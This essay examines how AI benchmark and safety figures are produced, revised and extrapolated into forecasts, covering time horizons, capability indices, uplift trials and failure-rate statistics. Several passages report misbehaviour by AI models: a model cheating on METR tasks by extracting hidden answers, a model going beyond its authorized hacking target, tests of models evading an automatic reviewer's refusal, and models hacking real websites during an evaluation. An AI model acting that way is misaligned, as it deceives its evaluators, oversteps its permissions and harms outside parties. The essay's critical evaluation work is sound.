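Epoch AI found that changing the harness, which it calls the scaffold, changed scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. It gives these as plain percentages, presumably meaning percentage points. Both figures are much larger than the differences among the leading models on DeepSWE.

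A model's score can also depend on the application programming interface (API) through which developers reach it, and a company may offer an older and a newer one. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer API. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own API and the standard one on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The gap between Anthropic's and Meta's AutomationBench scores for Opus 5 is about the same size, so a gap that large can arise without any change in the model.

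An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, and found that every model's scores differed between providers. Some providers returned empty or truncated answers, and others imposed lower length limits than they advertised. At one provider, requests sent through an intermediary lost the reasoning-effort setting, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

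The experiment somewhat exaggerates the problem for published scores. To show how an unreliable provider affects scores, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. For its own public results, it normally keeps retrying until the errors are gone. The problem affected newer models more than established ones, which is unfortunate because a new model's first scores attract the most attention.

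### Figures that changed after the launch

OpenAI changed its Astra table after publishing it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement from September 3 with the version online the next day. The table changed again after that article, as the last column shows.

| Result | First copy | Later on September 3 | September 4 | Later table |
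|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The relative gap between Astra's and Sol's hallucination rates was larger with the temporary figures than with the original ones, but the absolute gap was smaller. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's (8.0 percentage points) with the original figures and 79% lower (7.4 percentage points) with the temporary ones.

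The changes in Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score reflect only a few problems. Its successive scores on the 41 private problems correspond to 36, 32, 34 and again 36 correct answers. Astra's score did not change, so its reduction in errors relative to Fable 5.1 went from 80% to 89% and then 86%, briefly, before returning to 80%.

OpenAI has published two ExploitBench scores for Sol, 5.5% and 11.5%, from an internal test with 20 recent software vulnerabilities. Astra scored 39.0% on this test, which is 7.1 times Sol's lower score and 3.4 times the higher one. OpenAI told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the 11.5% reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It restored the 5.5% in the later table, but said in a footnote that this figure was "an artifact" of a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face. These two explanations support different scores.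 OpenAI was right to publish both scores, but a reader who skips the footnotes sees only the lower one, which makes Astra's improvement look twice as large.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that its corrections were its best estimates. Chance variation does not fully explain the changes, because fresh runs would rarely return both hallucination rates to exactly their original values. More likely, OpenAI had two sets of results from different settings and changed its mind about which to publish.

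The evidence does not show a consistent attempt to favour Astra. OpenAI also raised the scores of Anthropic's models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, from 56.6% to 58.1% for Fable 5.1 and from 54.5% to 56.4% for Opus 5. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Forlini that settings often change in the last days before a launch, and proposed that companies explain what changed whenever they revise a score. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They described repeated testing under different conditions as a way to maximise scores, and complained that OpenAI's technical report did not even give the number of questions on its hallucination test.

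### The highest score at any effort

Forlini found that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch listed a score of 98.6% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, while the published score was above 99.9%. The score changed because the two figures come from different effort settings. ARC Prize's results show 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI states under its table that scores are "the maximum at any effort".

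Reporting the highest score across effort levels raises a model's result even if effort makes no difference. Suppose a model has a true score of 80% at all six effort levels, and its score varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of six independent runs will average about 82.5%. An equally capable model tested once will average 80%, so the table will show, on average, a false lead of about 2.5 points.

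If the true score varies with effort, the maximum shows what the model can do at its best setting. But each row may use a different setting, so customers can't expect any single effort level to produce every score in the column. A company could avoid both problems by choosing the effort level on separate practice tasks, or by publishing the score and cost at every level, as ARC Prize did.

### Which model produced the answers

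A column labelled with one model's name may include another model's results. Anthropic's Fable models refuse many questions on sensitive subjects. In testing Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI passed the refused questions to Opus 5 and disclosed this in a footnote. The 58.1% in the table therefore combines the two models' results.

The way refusals are counted can affect a model's score more than the quality of its answers. Suppose Fable 5.1 refused 20% of the questions, and Opus 5 got its usual 56.4% on those. Fable's own answers would then have averaged 58.5%, almost the same as the published score. If OpenAI had given refusals zero, Fable would have scored 46.8%. OpenAI doesn't say in the footnote how many questions Fable refused, so readers can't do this calculation with real figures.

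The blended score is fair for a customer whose software switches models in the same way, but other customers would get the refusals instead.

OpenAI treated refusals differently elsewhere in the same table. It left both Fable models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. For ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, it used scores from Anthropic's Mythos models, which it describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. The 30.4% listed under Fable 5.1 helps someone assess what the underlying model could do, but most of Anthropic's customers could not get that result.

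OpenAI also gave Astra extra instructions on FrontierCode, which tests whether code is good enough to merge into a project. It told Astra to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI said the wording was similar to its Codex instructions and that it had not optimised the instructions for the test. Even with these instructions, Astra scored 64.5% on the extended version, 0.4 points below Fable 5.

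### Earlier cases

Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 led to an early dispute over scores obtained under different settings. Google announced a score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra had produced 32 reasoned answers to each question, while GPT-4 had answered directly after seeing five examples. Gemini Ultra scored lower than GPT-4 when both saw five examples (83.7% to 86.4%) and higher when both produced 32 answers (90.0% to 87.3%).

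In May 2024, OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-4o used the lower figure for Gemini Ultra, 83.7%. GPT-4o's 88.7% came from a test in which it reasoned before answering. When it answered directly after five examples, it scored 87.2%, so its lead under matched settings was 3.5 points instead of 5.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the 74.5% that Anthropic had just announced for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI had run only 477 of the 500 tasks, as it had for o3 and o4-mini, so GPT-5's score on the full set could have been anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. In its launch presentation, OpenAI also showed a chart on which the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bar for 69.1%. The printed numbers were correct, and OpenAI later fixed the chart.

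The same year, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal version that the public could not use. Meta denied it. According to Forlini, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

### Tests that would settle these disputes

The most useful missing result for ARC-AGI-3 is Sol's score in the adapter harness on the semi-private games. If Sol scored about 30%, the difference between the models would account for roughly 70 of the 92 points between the two headline figures. If it scored 80%, most of the gap would come from the harness, and Astra's main advance over Sol would be its ability to perform well when its reasoning is deleted.

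Astra's adapter runs cost between $17,332 and $23,457 each. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much for Astra as for Sol, so a run with Sol would probably cost less unless it needed far more tokens. Both models should play the same games at the same effort levels, preferably several times. Adding Opus 5 with Anthropic's own context features would show whether OpenAI's settings give its models an advantage or only remove a disadvantage.

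A company publishing a launch table can't rerun every rival model on every benchmark, but it could rerun one on each and compare the result with the score the model's developer published. If Meta had done this on AutomationBench, it would have seen the difference between 50.3% and 26.9% before publication. It could then have found the cause, or at least warned readers not to compare its figures with Anthropic's.

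The table should also identify the source of each score, with its harness, effort level and date. Companies already collect most of this information but scatter it among footnotes and methodology pages. The row that caused the trouble in September needed only two labels, "99.9% (adapter harness)" and "7.8% (standard harness)".

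## From benchmark scores to forecasts of risk

Governments and AI developers want to know when AI systems will be able to do dangerous things, such as carry out long cyberattacks or run AI research without people. Forecasters usually answer by extending the trend in past test results. Some errors in those results can move the forecast by years, while others hardly affect it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

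Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizon more often than any other measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by timing people on a suite of tasks, which has grown from the 170 that Ord analysed to about 230. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so one slow worker affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average.) Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate.

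The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Two numbers describe each model. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

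h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On the same curve, Opus 4.6 has a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour task, although the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and its 98% horizon is about one minute. Ord's half-life model would give quite different figures at such extremes.

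### How firm the estimates are

In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that passes nearly every task in the suite has too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again described these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

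Cheating by models has made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores cheating attempts.

| Scoring of attempts with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
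|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, seems the most sensible for measuring what a model can do within the rules. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low.

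Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), found that reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. In one test, he replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The change allowed a steeper curve, which crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

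Barry also removed the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the suite. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Barry suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can matter, and he considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistics.

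### Why a 12-hour horizon is not 12 hours of work

A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. People often misread the figure to mean that a model can replace a worker for 12 hours.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 would be no use to an employer whose tasks resembled those it always failed, even with repeated attempts.

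The people METR timed were also new to the work. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who lacks an established employee's background. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's code. The same task could therefore count as two hours or 12 minutes, depending on whom METR timed.

Thomas Kwa, one of the main contributors to the original paper, described further limits in writing for METR (2026). Horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Halving the number of human interventions may not halve the labour, because the remaining failures are likely to be harder to resolve. Kwa also thinks it makes little sense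 to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The method resembles the one behind modern IQ tests. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks they were tested on overlap enough to link them. Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models were tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

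Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1. A model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. That gap depends on the shape of the curve used to convert scores into units. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give a different gap.

Epoch AI has to choose the zero point and unit size of its scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale. It would therefore be meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because its score is 15% higher.

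Epoch AI also reports "a 90% acceleration in April 2024". This means that the best score rose 1.9 times as many points per year after that date as before, not that models became 90% more capable. Epoch AI compares this acceleration with one of 40% in METR's horizons in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

How much progress appears to have accelerated depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. In Epoch AI's table, the best score rose from 127.3 in April 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. A straight line from March 2022 to April 2024 gives an earlier pace of 4.2 points a year, so the later pace looks about four times as fast. Starting the line three months earlier, with Google's GLaM, gives an earlier pace of 7.9 points a year, so the later pace looks only 2.1 times as fast. A line fitted to many models is more stable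 than either calculation, but it still depends on a few early models with wide margins of error.

Lewis suggests that the tests could partly explain both accelerations. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and many of them test mathematics and coding, where newer models excel. METR's suite also changes, from very short software tasks to longer ones, and its raw scores start rising faster at about that point. If Lewis is right, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems. He calls his case "far from conclusive". The new benchmarks arrived at the same time as models trained to reason, so the dates alone can't separate the two explanations.

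### Converting points into months

Points on the index mean little to most people, so writers convert them into time. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a 5-point lead equals 5/14 of a year, or about four months. At 28 points a year, the same lead would equal about two months.

Claims that open-weight models (those anyone can download) are some number of months behind closed ones rest on similar arithmetic. One common method converts the gap in points into months by assuming a rate of progress. Another looks up when a closed model first reached the open model's score. The table applies both methods to Epoch AI's scores, using the best closed model available on the day each open model came out.

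| Open model | Score | Gap to best closed model | Lag at 14 points a year | Time since a closed model reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.3 | 3.0 points | 2.5 months | 1.1 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 145.3 | 3.5 points | 3.0 months | 3.3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 145.1 | 5.3 points | 4.5 months | 6.7 months |

A writer could accurately describe Kimi K2 Thinking as four and a half months behind or nearly seven. The lower figure assumes that closed models improve by 14 points a year, but they had improved at less than half that pace since April. Twelve days after Kimi's release, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, which raised Kimi's lag at the assumed pace from 4.5 months to 7.7. Kimi's score is also uncertain by about two points either way, equivalent to almost two months at that pace.

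For someone worried about misuse, the useful lag is the time between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anybody can download. An index can't show this lag because it averages many abilities, and an open model might be two months behind in mathematics but a year behind in hacking.

### How far an error moves a date

Suppose the best horizon is H today and doubles every d months. It will reach a threshold T in

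d·log₂(T/H)

months. If every measured horizon is too high by a constant factor b, the true starting point is H/b, and the wait becomes d·log₂(bT/H). The threshold date is therefore later by

d·log₂(b)

Dividing every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate, but it does move the forecast date. If horizons are overstated by a factor of 4 and double every four months, the date moves later by two doublings, or eight months. If they double every seven months, it moves later by 14 months.

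The table applies this to some of the problems above, assuming a doubling every four months.

| Correction | Horizon shrinks by a factor of | Threshold date moves by |
|---|---|---|
| A different curve | up to 1.5 | up to 2.5 months |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 1.7 | 3 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% (Opus 4.6) | 10 | 13 months |
| Cheating counted as failure, not success (GPT-5.6 Sol) | over 24 | over 18 months |
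| Visual computer use instead of software | 40 to 100 | 21 to 27 months |

Forecasters can tolerate most of these errors if they give dates to the nearest few years. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every future doubling. Going from 12 hours to 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of work, takes 3.8 doublings. That is 15 months if each doubling takes four months and 27 months if each takes seven.

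A bias that grows over time changes the doubling time. If the measured horizon doubles every d months and the factor by which it is overstated doubles every g months, the true horizon grows at a rate of 1/d − 1/g doublings a month. If d is 4 and g is 12, the true horizon doubles every six months instead of every four.

Several of the known biases may well be growing. Barry's corrections mostly lower the horizons of the newest models, which are closest to the limit of the suite. If a correction cut today's best horizon by 40% and left last year's alone, an eightfold rise over the year would become a 4.8-fold rise, and the doubling time would lengthen from 4 months to 5.3. Kwa adds that developers can train models on any task a computer can grade, so models may improve faster on METR's kind of task than on ordinary work. He also relays a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have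 no measured human completion times, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Exam percentiles in *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AI could plausibly match human AI researchers by 2027. To show how fast models were improving, he compared them to schoolchildren and cited the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams, including the bar exam result that Martínez corrected.

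The correction lowers GPT-4's level by about one standard deviation but barely changes its improvement over GPT-3.5, so it has little effect on the argument about pace. On a bell curve, OpenAI's percentiles, the 10th for GPT-3.5 and the 90th for GPT-4, are 2.6 standard deviations apart. On Martínez's curve for first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 is about 2.2 standard deviations below the average and GPT-4 about 0.3 above it, a gain of 2.5.

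Aschenbrenner, however, derived the date from growth in computing power and better algorithms, not from the percentiles. He assumed that the next few years of growth would bring a jump in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. No percentile, corrected or not, can test that assumption, because you can't tell from the spread of scores among law graduates how far a good bar candidate is from a good AI researcher.

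### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Its forecast of when AI would outperform human programmers drew on METR's data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

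The group gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before, rather than simply extending METR's line. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, at which point the horizon is infinite.

On such a curve, the starting horizon matters much less. If the threshold was originally ten doublings away, correcting a fourfold overstatement delays the forecast date by only 2.7 months, compared with eight months if the doubling time is constant. The blogger titotal made this a central criticism in June 2025, showing that the forecast barely moved even when the starting horizon was absurdly short. The group accepted some of titotal's points and revised its model, but defended the accelerating curve. Kwa agrees there is a good argument for it, since an AI that could do everything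 people can would have no upper limit on its horizon.

The argument for acceleration doesn't establish how strong it will be. Kwa points out that in the group's later model, released in December 2025, changing the one parameter that controls acceleration can move the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. METR's data can't yet narrow that range much. The later model put the automation of coding several years later than the original had. A simplified version that Kwa built, summarised in METR's *Notes*, projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

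Readers could check some of the original forecasts within months. Soon after GPT-5's release, a commenter in a forum thread started by tdko pointed out that *AI 2027* had forecast 85% on SWE-bench by the end of that month, while the best score was about 75%. The scenario's accelerating curve also reached a four-hour time horizon at the end of 2025, which the commenter said was eight times GPT-5's. That ratio makes sense only for the 80% horizon, because GPT-5's 50% horizon exceeded two hours.

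METR estimated that GPT-5.2, released that December, had a time horizon of 55 minutes at 80% success and 6 hours 34 minutes at 50%. The 80% figure was lower than the forecast of four hours by a factor of 4.4, which is about eight and a half months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. Anyone who compared the forecast with the 50% figure would have wrongly concluded that progress had been faster than forecast.

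By late 2026, another measure pointed the other way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. He puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. A year of progress at the old pace would take about nine months at the low end of that interval and four months at the high end.

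Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". The forecast depends mostly on that condition. A single doubling of the pace could be a one-time step or part of a process that keeps feeding on itself, and only further measurements can distinguish the two. Outsiders also can't check the acceleration from which the extrapolation starts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

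Correcting the level of METR's horizons therefore does little to undermine the forecast in *AI 2027*, but the date it forecasts still depends on how strong the acceleration turns out to be.

### Seven doublings in seven months

A 2026 essay written after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview extrapolated much further. It started from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and used a jump in Anthropic's version of the capability index to estimate that Mythos Preview was 2.86 doublings ahead, at 87 hours. It then supposed that horizons would double every month for the last seven months of 2026. Seven doublings multiply 87 hours by 128, giving 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

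The essay does not present this as a likely outcome. It calls the numbers extremely uncertain. Its calculation assumes that Mythos Preview was not an outlier, but the essay concludes that it probably was, and notes that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend. A reader who sees only the figure of 11,136 hours would not know about these caveats.

The starting point of 87 hours was probably too high. By the essay's own reading of the chart, Mythos Preview had gained about six months of progress, which gives 48 hours at three months per doubling. METR's later interval for an early version of the model had an upper end of 55 hours. But the doubling time affects the result far more, as the table of horizons after seven months shows.

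| Starting horizon | Doubling every month | Every two months | Every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 hours | 11,136 hours | 984 hours | 438 hours |
| 16 hours | 2,048 hours | 181 hours | 81 hours |

Starting from 16 hours divides the answer by about 5. Using the three-month doubling time that the essay gives for the period since 2024 divides it by 25. The monthly doubling came from a rough midpoint between two estimates of how much progress had sped up, both of which depended heavily on one model. This forecast is the weakest of those discussed here because it applies its least reliable number, the monthly doubling, seven times.

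METR's original long-run forecast is much more robust. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Kwa says that extending the trend would have models completing month-long tasks by 2030. If the horizons were overstated by a factor of 4, that date would be 14 months later. The faster growth since 2024 would make it earlier.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Forecasters most need longer tasks with measured human completion times. These are expensive because timing two people on each of 100 40-hour tasks takes 8,000 hours of skilled work, or about four years of one person's working time. Some of the tasks should involve working with other people, because most projects that last months do, and METR's current tasks are all self-contained. Estimating a 99% horizon would be harder still. Kwa thinks it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths,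 with well under 1% of them faulty.

Evaluators could test Lewis's explanation for the acceleration by running models from before and after 2024 on the same benchmarks, then calculating the index separately for the old benchmarks and the new ones. If progress also speeds up on the old benchmarks, changes in the benchmarks can't account for all of the acceleration. The old benchmarks would need enough difficult questions to distinguish the newest models.

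Evaluators should also compare test results with real work and repeat the comparison for each generation of models. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests. If that share stays the same from one generation to the next, the tests overstate success by a constant factor, but if it rises, part of the apparent progress comes from models getting better at passing tests.

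Measures from outside the laboratory, such as revenue, can also mislead. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He also notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another starts with revenue of 1 and grows tenfold, their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold over three years, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

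Forecasts of automated AI research depend most directly on how much time AI saves researchers, which a time horizon doesn't measure. Kwa proposes recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the model's output and doing the rest by hand. METR could compare those records with the time similar tasks take without AI, and see whether models with longer horizons speed up research more.

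## Numbers in laboratories' safety reports

AI developers also use test results to decide whether to release a model and how tightly to restrict it. Their safety policies require stronger safeguards for models that cross certain thresholds. Whether a model crosses one can depend on how the developer turns its results into a number.

### Uplift in Anthropic's bioweapons-planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how much its models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, which graders then scored. The control group could use only the internet, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. The group using the smaller Claude Sonnet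 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

Under Anthropic's risk model, an uplift of up to 2.8 times was acceptable, and one of 5 times or more was a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out a need for stricter safeguards. It released Opus 4 with those safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them.

An uplift ratio depends as much on the score of the control group, which works without the model, as on the score of the group that uses it. In the table, the Opus 4 group's score stays at 63% and only the control group's score changes.

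| Control group | Opus 4 group | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 63% | 4.2 | 48 points |
| 22.5% | 63% | 2.8 | 40.5 points |
| 25% (actual) | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points |
| 40% | 63% | 1.6 | 23 points |

The plans written with Opus 4 are equally good in every row, but a more capable control group makes the model look safer. The actual result would have reached the 2.8 threshold if the control group's average had been 2.5 points lower. In a group of nine, one person scoring 22.5 points lower would have that effect. No result could have reached the upper threshold, because the maximum score of 100% is only four times the control group's average of 25%.

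Small groups also leave the ratio very uncertain. If each group had nine people and their scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.7 to 3.8. Anthropic's caution was reasonable because the trial could not show whether the model's true ratio was above or below 2.8.

### What "90% better" is a percentage of

AISI said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best models were up to 90% better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The figure is the relative difference between the models' test scores and the experts' average. It can't be a difference in percentage points unless the experts averaged 10% or less. If they averaged 40%, a model that is 90% better scores 76%. If they averaged 20%, it scores 38% and still gets most questions wrong. By the same arithmetic, o3 was 98% better than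 the virologists it outscored.

AISI also reported that non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure with AI than with the internet alone. That could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%, which would justify quite different safeguards.

Two studies published in 2026 show that uplift depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with language models answered biology questions on a computer 4.2 times as accurately as novices without them (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). The models often did better alone than with the novices, so this figure may understate what a skilled user could get from them.

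The other study, a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Four of the 77 with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). These counts are far too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

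The participants used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't show what current models would do. But it does weaken the inference from good written answers to successful laboratory work. A developer that applies a threshold of 2.8 to a written test can't assume that the same number indicates the same danger in a laboratory.

### Zero failures, and how many trials

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test of whether a model keeps to its assigned target when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

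Zero events in a test do not imply a true rate of zero. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each of n independent trials, it gets through all of them without an incident with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, zero failures in 30 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 10%, zero in 300 with up to 1%, and zero in 3,000 with up to 0.1%.

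OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of trials behind either percentage, but readers can work out a minimum from the results table, which lists Sol's rate more precisely, as 48.2%. If each trial counts as either a pass or a failure, the smallest test that could produce that figure has 56 trials, with 27 failures. If Astra also had 56 trials, with no failures, its true rate could still be as high as 5%. The improvement over Sol is not in doubt, since chance would almost never account for a drop from 27 failures to none. But a company that plans to run 100,000 such tasks needs to know whether to expect 5,000 violations or five, and 56 trials are too few to determine that.

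A weaker comparison in the same table comes from a test of whether models try to get around a refusal by OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Sol scored 0.29% and Astra 0.00%. Sol's figure could be a single event in about 345 trials. If Astra also had 345 trials, its result would be consistent with a true rate of up to 0.87%, three times Sol's measured rate, so the two scores would not show an improvement. With 10,000 trials each, 29 events against none would be strong evidence of one. Readers need the trial counts to know how strong the evidence is.

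The rule of three also assumes independent trials, so running 50 scenarios 20 times each may provide little more information than 50 trials.

Some failures are too rare for ordinary tests to find reliably. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report of the same name, Mowshowitz notes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an Anthropic evaluation, and that three of these cases, about one in 47,000, involved hacking real websites. A test of 1,000 runs would miss such behaviour 98% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 47,000, a tester would need about 141,000 runs with no hacking.

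Comparisons of failure rates also depend on whether the test includes a product's safeguards. On OpenAI's internal benchmark for safe computer use, Sol failed 22.0% of the time and Astra 2.4%, a ratio of about nine. With the automatic reviewer switched on, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, a ratio of about 2.4. The larger ratio is the better guide to how the models themselves differ, but a customer who uses the reviewer would get a better idea from the smaller one of how much safer it is to switch from Sol to Astra.

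### Slopes before and after a model

Anthropic also watches for signs that AI is speeding up AI research, since its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a dramatic acceleration. It measures the pace with its own version of the Epoch index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version combines internal and external benchmarks. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the scores.

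Anthropic plots its best models' scores against time and chooses one model as a breakpoint. It fits a straight line to the scores before that model and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. When it did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ratio depended heavily on which model it chose as the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
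|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

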